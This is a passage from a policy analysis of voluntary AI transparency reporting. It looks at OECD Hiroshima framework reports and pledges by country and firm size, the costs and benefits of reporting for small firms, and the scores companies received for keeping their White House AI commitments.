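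The more practical problem is that private channels leave some people out. A large hospital group can demand B's test results before it signs, while a practice with two doctors may get only a brochure. A researcher who wants to know whether note-taking assistants in general do worse with accented speech would have to ask every company separately, and each could refuse. Private channels are therefore a reason for B to keep its public report short, but not a good reason to publish nothing.

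The argument that deployers should mainly read reports rather than write them is stronger, but deployers alone know a few things. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms such as HubSpot's generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, so a supplier's report cannot show whether anyone did. Companies' ordinary public reports do not seem to fill the gap either. Partnership on AI's *Companies are using AI more than ever* found less than expected in formal corporate reporting about the risks and opportunities of using AI further down the supply chain. It accepts that each company has to judge which topics matter to its own business, so some omissions may be reasonable, such as those of a ferry company with only one chatbot.

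A hospital that drafts thousands of medical notes with AI has more to report, though it would not need to answer 22 questions to do so. It could list the AI products it uses with patients, explain who checks their output and how it tells patients about the AI, and say how many errors it found and passed on to the supplier. It should also say how many signed notes it checked against the recordings, because a hospital that never checks will have no errors to report.

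## Why smaller and downstream firms report or stay out

A hospital group like C could publish a useful report of one or two pages, but no such group appears to have filed one under the Hiroshima framework. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed 60 reports from 44 organisations.

### Who has reported

Large companies filed 18 of the first 24 reports, and Bogen and colleagues list none from B's size class. Many small firms have probably never heard of the framework. The 17 organisations on the task force that helped to design it did know about it, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had reported. They do not name the 17, and some may have had little AI of their own to write about. Most of the developers and deployers in the HAIP Partners Community, which helps governments to promote the framework, did report. Having publicly backed the framework, they would have looked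 odd if they had ignored it.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Of the 35 organisations in the second round, 19 were new and 16 had also reported in 2025, assuming that Google returned, which is very probable. On the same assumption, 12 of the 18 large organisations among the first 24 reported again, as did three of the six smaller ones. These numbers are too small to show that small organisations are more likely to stop reporting.

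### Pledges and reports

At the launch of version 1, the OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had pledged to complete it. All 13 were large, and all reported that year, although Amazon did not report until 31 October.

A much smaller share of the organisations that pledged to report under version 2.0 have done so so far. In May 2026 the OECD named 55 that had pledged, not counting Google, which very probably pledged too. By 19 November, 20 of the 55 had reported. The other 35 may need more time, and the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. But at the same point after the first launch, 12 of the 13 organisations that had pledged had reported.

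The 55 are more varied than the first reporters. They include general-purpose model developers such as OpenAI, Mistral AI and Cohere, and consultancies such as Capgemini. Jimini AI and Jus Mundi make tools for lawyers. RATP and the online retailer Zalando are closer to C, since they mainly use AI to run another business. Several are specialised firms. Voxist works on speech recognition, pyannote makes software that works out who is speaking in a recording, and Qubit Pharmaceuticals uses computer models to look for new drugs. None of those three had reported by 19 November.

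The OECD did not give the pledgers' sizes, but based on public information, roughly 25 have 250 or more employees and roughly 30 have fewer.

| Organisations that pledged | Number | Had reported by 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2025 | 15 | 10 |
| New to the framework | 40 | 10 |
| Large (estimate) | about 25 | 15 |
| Small or medium-sized (estimate) | about 30 | 5 |

Most of the organisations that had reported before are large, so experience and size overlap. But among the 40 newcomers, about six of 13 large organisations had reported, compared with four of 27 smaller ones. The OECD designed version 2.0 with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises and seems to have persuaded many of them to pledge, but few of those have reported so far.

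A missing pledge does not reliably predict that an organisation will stay out either. Nine organisations from the first round were absent from the May list. Five of them reported anyway: Anthropic, NTT, Hitachi, the Romanian firm MGOIT and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI. The other four, AI21 Labs, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake, have not reported since. The four reports the OECD published in November all came from little-known organisations that had made no pledge, including By My Side Labs in South Korea and Odysai in France.

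### French firms and the G7 presidency

No French organisation reported in 2025, even though the OECD launched version 1 at a summit in Paris. A year later France had more reports than any other country. It also led in pledges. Of the 55 organisations that made them, 18 are clearly based outside France and most of the other 37 are French.

France's G7 presidency in 2026 probably explains much of the change. The OECD launched version 2.0 at an event run by Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU. Two Tech7 members, Numeum and AFNUM, are French, according to Bitkom's *Joint Declaration TECH7 2026* (2026). A start-up in Lyon could easily have heard about the framework from one of them, and a pledge cost it nothing.

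The new form arrived at the same time, but it probably doesn't explain most of the newcomers in 2026. An easier form should have attracted firms everywhere, and only nine newcomers came from outside France. The French pledges also look more like a response to a campaign than a settled plan to report. By 19 November, eight of the 37 French pledgers had reported, compared with 12 of the 18 based elsewhere.

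Holding the G7 presidency does not by itself lead a country's organisations to report. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 ministers credited the Italian presidency of 2024 and the Canadian presidency of 2025 with advancing the framework. Canada's reports rose from two to four, but no Italian or British organisation has ever reported.

A direct invitation may matter more. Japan had the most reports in the first round, and one of them came from ABEJA, an AI company with between 50 and 249 employees. The University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* reports that ABEJA's head of AI governance, Naohiro Furukawa, spoke about the decision at a Tokyo event in November 2025. He said a key reason for taking part was that Arisa Ema, one of the University of Tokyo researchers studying the framework, had asked the company to. If firms report because someone they know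 has asked them, the mix of countries and company sizes will depend heavily on who asks.

### What a report costs a small firm

The OECD's estimate of three to four hours to complete the form looks modest even for B. If the form took ten times as long, it would still take one person only a working week. But the OECD said in its guidance for the pilot that the time also depends on internal coordination, and it offered a Word copy of the form for staff to share.

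Most of the work comes before a firm starts writing its report. The *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) divides the development of AI governance into seven phases, and tells organisations preparing a Hiroshima report to assume that phase four or five is already in place. At the Tokyo event, Ema said the companies considering a report had already assessed their position, set out a vision and put an organisational structure in place. B may have done none of this, even if it has an engineer who checks draft notes very carefully. A shorter form, such as the proposed HAIP-lite, would save B some writing but not this earlier work.

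Ema and colleagues nevertheless present the framework as accessible to companies with limited resources, because it requires no audit and allows short answers. They encourage firms to be honest about what they have not yet done. The OECD would accept a report in which B admitted that it had no written AI policy. But the admission might hurt B's sales, because a hospital could read it, while a competitor with no policy and no report would have disclosed nothing.

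The people who prepared reports in Japan described quite different amounts of work. KDDI, a large telecoms company, used a generative AI model to draft answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the answers, consulted colleagues and obtained executive approval. This works well for a company that has already published a lot about itself. B has only a privacy notice and a product page, so a language model would have little to draw on and might invent the rest.

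ABEJA's position is closer to B's. Furukawa had been the only person responsible for AI governance there since 2020. He found some questions hard to interpret, including those on risk tiers and "unreasonable risk", but working through them helped him notice things he had overlooked. A firm that depends on one person may stop reporting when that person leaves or gets busy. ABEJA pledged to use version 2.0 but had not reported again by 19 November 2026, and it has not explained why.

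Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, told the same audience that reporting in English was a considerable burden for Japanese companies. A large exporter has translators, but B might have to rely on the engineer who writes the best English.

Reporting also carries a legal risk. The OECD publishes every answer in full without removing confidential material, and the firm alone is responsible for what it reveals, even by accident. Firm A could have its own lawyers read every line, but Firm B would have to pay an outside lawyer or risk that a sentence about its testing breaches a contract with a hospital.

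### Countries whose firms cannot report

Some firms have been unable to report even though their countries support the process. Of the 57 countries in the HAIP Friends Group in January 2026, Bogen and colleagues list 13 whose organisations could not report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The membership rule applies regardless of what a firm does or how well it does it. The Emirati company G42 could sign the Seoul commitments on frontier AI, but on this reading it could not publish a Hiroshima report. Firms in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may be eligible because the EU as a whole adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Indonesia and Thailand have applied to join the OECD, so their firms may become eligible.

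Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting organisations from every country in the Friends Group. This seems easy to justify, since the OECD would lose little by publishing a few more reports. The change would probably matter most to small firms, because a multinational may already have a subsidiary in an eligible country. But country rules explain only a small part of the low turnout, since British and Italian firms are eligible and none has reported.

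### What firms hope to gain

Large companies have given several reasons for reporting that would matter little to B. Miho Naganuma of NEC told the Tokyo audience that the company expected the Hiroshima discussions to influence future Japanese policy, and wanted industry's views to count from the design stage. Muneki Nemoto of NTT writes in the Tokyo handbook that the company's work on the process and on its own governance has attracted media coverage and positioned it as a leader in managing AI risk. B has nobody to send to policy meetings, and its questionnaire is unlikely to attract press coverage.

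B would be more interested in customers. Salesforce, which sells software to other businesses and reported in both rounds, regards transparency as a competitive advantage, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Ema and colleagues describe a report as a starting point for a client checking a supplier, with more detail to follow if the two do business. B could realistically expect the same. A hospital might read B's report before a first meeting, but would then send its own questions about doses, accents and patient data. B has to answer those anyway, so the public report would save it little work.

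Hospitals could change this calculation by counting a report in a supplier's favour. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers consider doing this in their purchasing, partnerships and funding, which implies that it is not yet common. If C gave suppliers that had reported even a few extra points in a tender, B would have a stronger reason to spend a week on the form than appeals to good practice give it.

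The evidence on investors is thinner. Ema and colleagues write that transparency has become a key factor directly influencing investment decisions. The OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* is more cautious, describing investors as only "beginning to treat trustworthy AI as a material business factor". B's investors probably ask first whether hospitals are renewing their contracts.

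Japanese firms have a further reason to report, because Japan's 2025 AI law makes businesses responsible for transparency and the government plans to align its guidelines with the Hiroshima process. Ema pointed out that a report does not amount to compliance with the law but can help a company prepare. This may partly explain why Japanese companies have kept reporting even though Japan no longer holds the G7 presidency.

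Ema and colleagues also expect small firms to gain credibility abroad and access to new markets. They drew their list of benefits from interviews with companies that had reported, and the 11 companies in their earlier study were all large. This benefit is therefore plausible, but little testimony from small firms supports it. The small firms that did report may also be unusual. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some smaller developers used their reports to advertise their expertise in compliance. A consultancy that sells advice on AI rules can show clients a completed report as a sample of its work, whereas writing one would distract B from its product.

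### What an OECD listing is worth

The OECD also puts each reporting firm's name, logo and report on a public page. This may reassure a hospital that has never heard of B. But OECD staff do not verify the answers, so a competitor that tests its assistant carelessly could fill in the form just as fully and appear on the same page.

C can therefore learn from the listing that B was willing to make public statements about its practices. This has some value because a customer or former employee could expose a false statement. But C cannot learn from the listing whether B's assistant is safer than one from a firm that stayed out.

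The OECD can remove a firm from the page for letting its report lapse or acting inconsistently with it. According to the OECD's pilot-stage *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may also remove a firm that turns out to be in an ineligible country, does not respond in time to a request for more information, or gave inaccurate answers. A dishonest firm would worry most about the rule on inaccurate answers, but that rule is also the hardest to apply without checking the answers.

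The one-year limit is easier to apply. Nine organisations that reported in 2025 had not done so again by 19 November 2026, and six of them, including SoftBank, KYP.ai and TELUS Digital, had last reported in May 2025 or earlier. Their old reports were still on the OECD's public list. The OECD may be keeping them as an archive or giving firms time to switch to the new form. It may also have relaxed the rule, since at the launch of version 2.0 it only invited organisations to update their reports annually. Readers cannot assume that every organisation on the list has reported within the past year.

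### Why later White House signatories scored lower

A company that joins a voluntary scheme may still not show what it has done. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well all 16 kept their commitments.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. They looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024, so a company got no credit for unpublished work. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

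The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, including OpenAI, which had the highest score at 83.3%. The eight that signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, averaged 44.6%. Apple scored 13.3%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. For the September group, the White House kept essentially the same commitments but changed their scope from models more powerful than any on the market to models more powerful than the company's own best. Their main example of poor fit is the promise to protect model weights, which makes little sense for a company that mostly does not train models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

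One can test this explanation by averaging their scores for each commitment.

| Commitment | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting on models | 76% | 61% |
| Sharing information on risks | 75% | 38% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 57% | 21% |
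| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% |

If poor fit were the main cause, the gap should shrink once the badly fitting commitments are gone. Without the three indicators on model weights, the averages rise to 72% and 48%, and the gap stays at about 24 points. (Wang and colleagues give conflicting scores for Palantir on this commitment, but leaving it out also removes that problem.)

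The gap is still 24 points, with averages of 68% and 44%, after excluding three more commitments that a sceptic could object to. The first is sharing information, for which companies got credit largely through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The second is attacking a model to find out whether it helps with biological weapons, which is mainly a job for its developer. The third is labelling audio and image content, where companies that make no such models received full marks, inflating both averages. The 16 remaining indicators cover subjects such as publishing a product's limitations, protecting children and rewarding people who find flaws.

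Poor fit explains some of the zero scores but very little of the difference between the groups, because the later signatories published less even on subjects that apply to almost any AI company. It is harder to tell whether they also did less. Salesforce, for instance, had a bug bounty programme but got no credit for it because it did not specify that the programme covered AI.

Lack of time is not a convincing explanation for low scores, since both the July and September signatories had more than 15 months. The signing date itself may not matter much, because Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored only 36.7%, below the September group's average. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are used to writing publicly about safety, which may matter more.

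None of this is direct evidence about firms of B's size, because the September group includes some of the world's largest technology companies. Apple scored zero on marking audio and images although it has models that make them, and a lack of staff is unlikely to be the reason. But the scores are a reason for caution about role-based questions. With them, B would face fewer awkward questions about model weights it has never seen, but firms probably would not disclose much more unless customers, investors or governments gave them a reason to.
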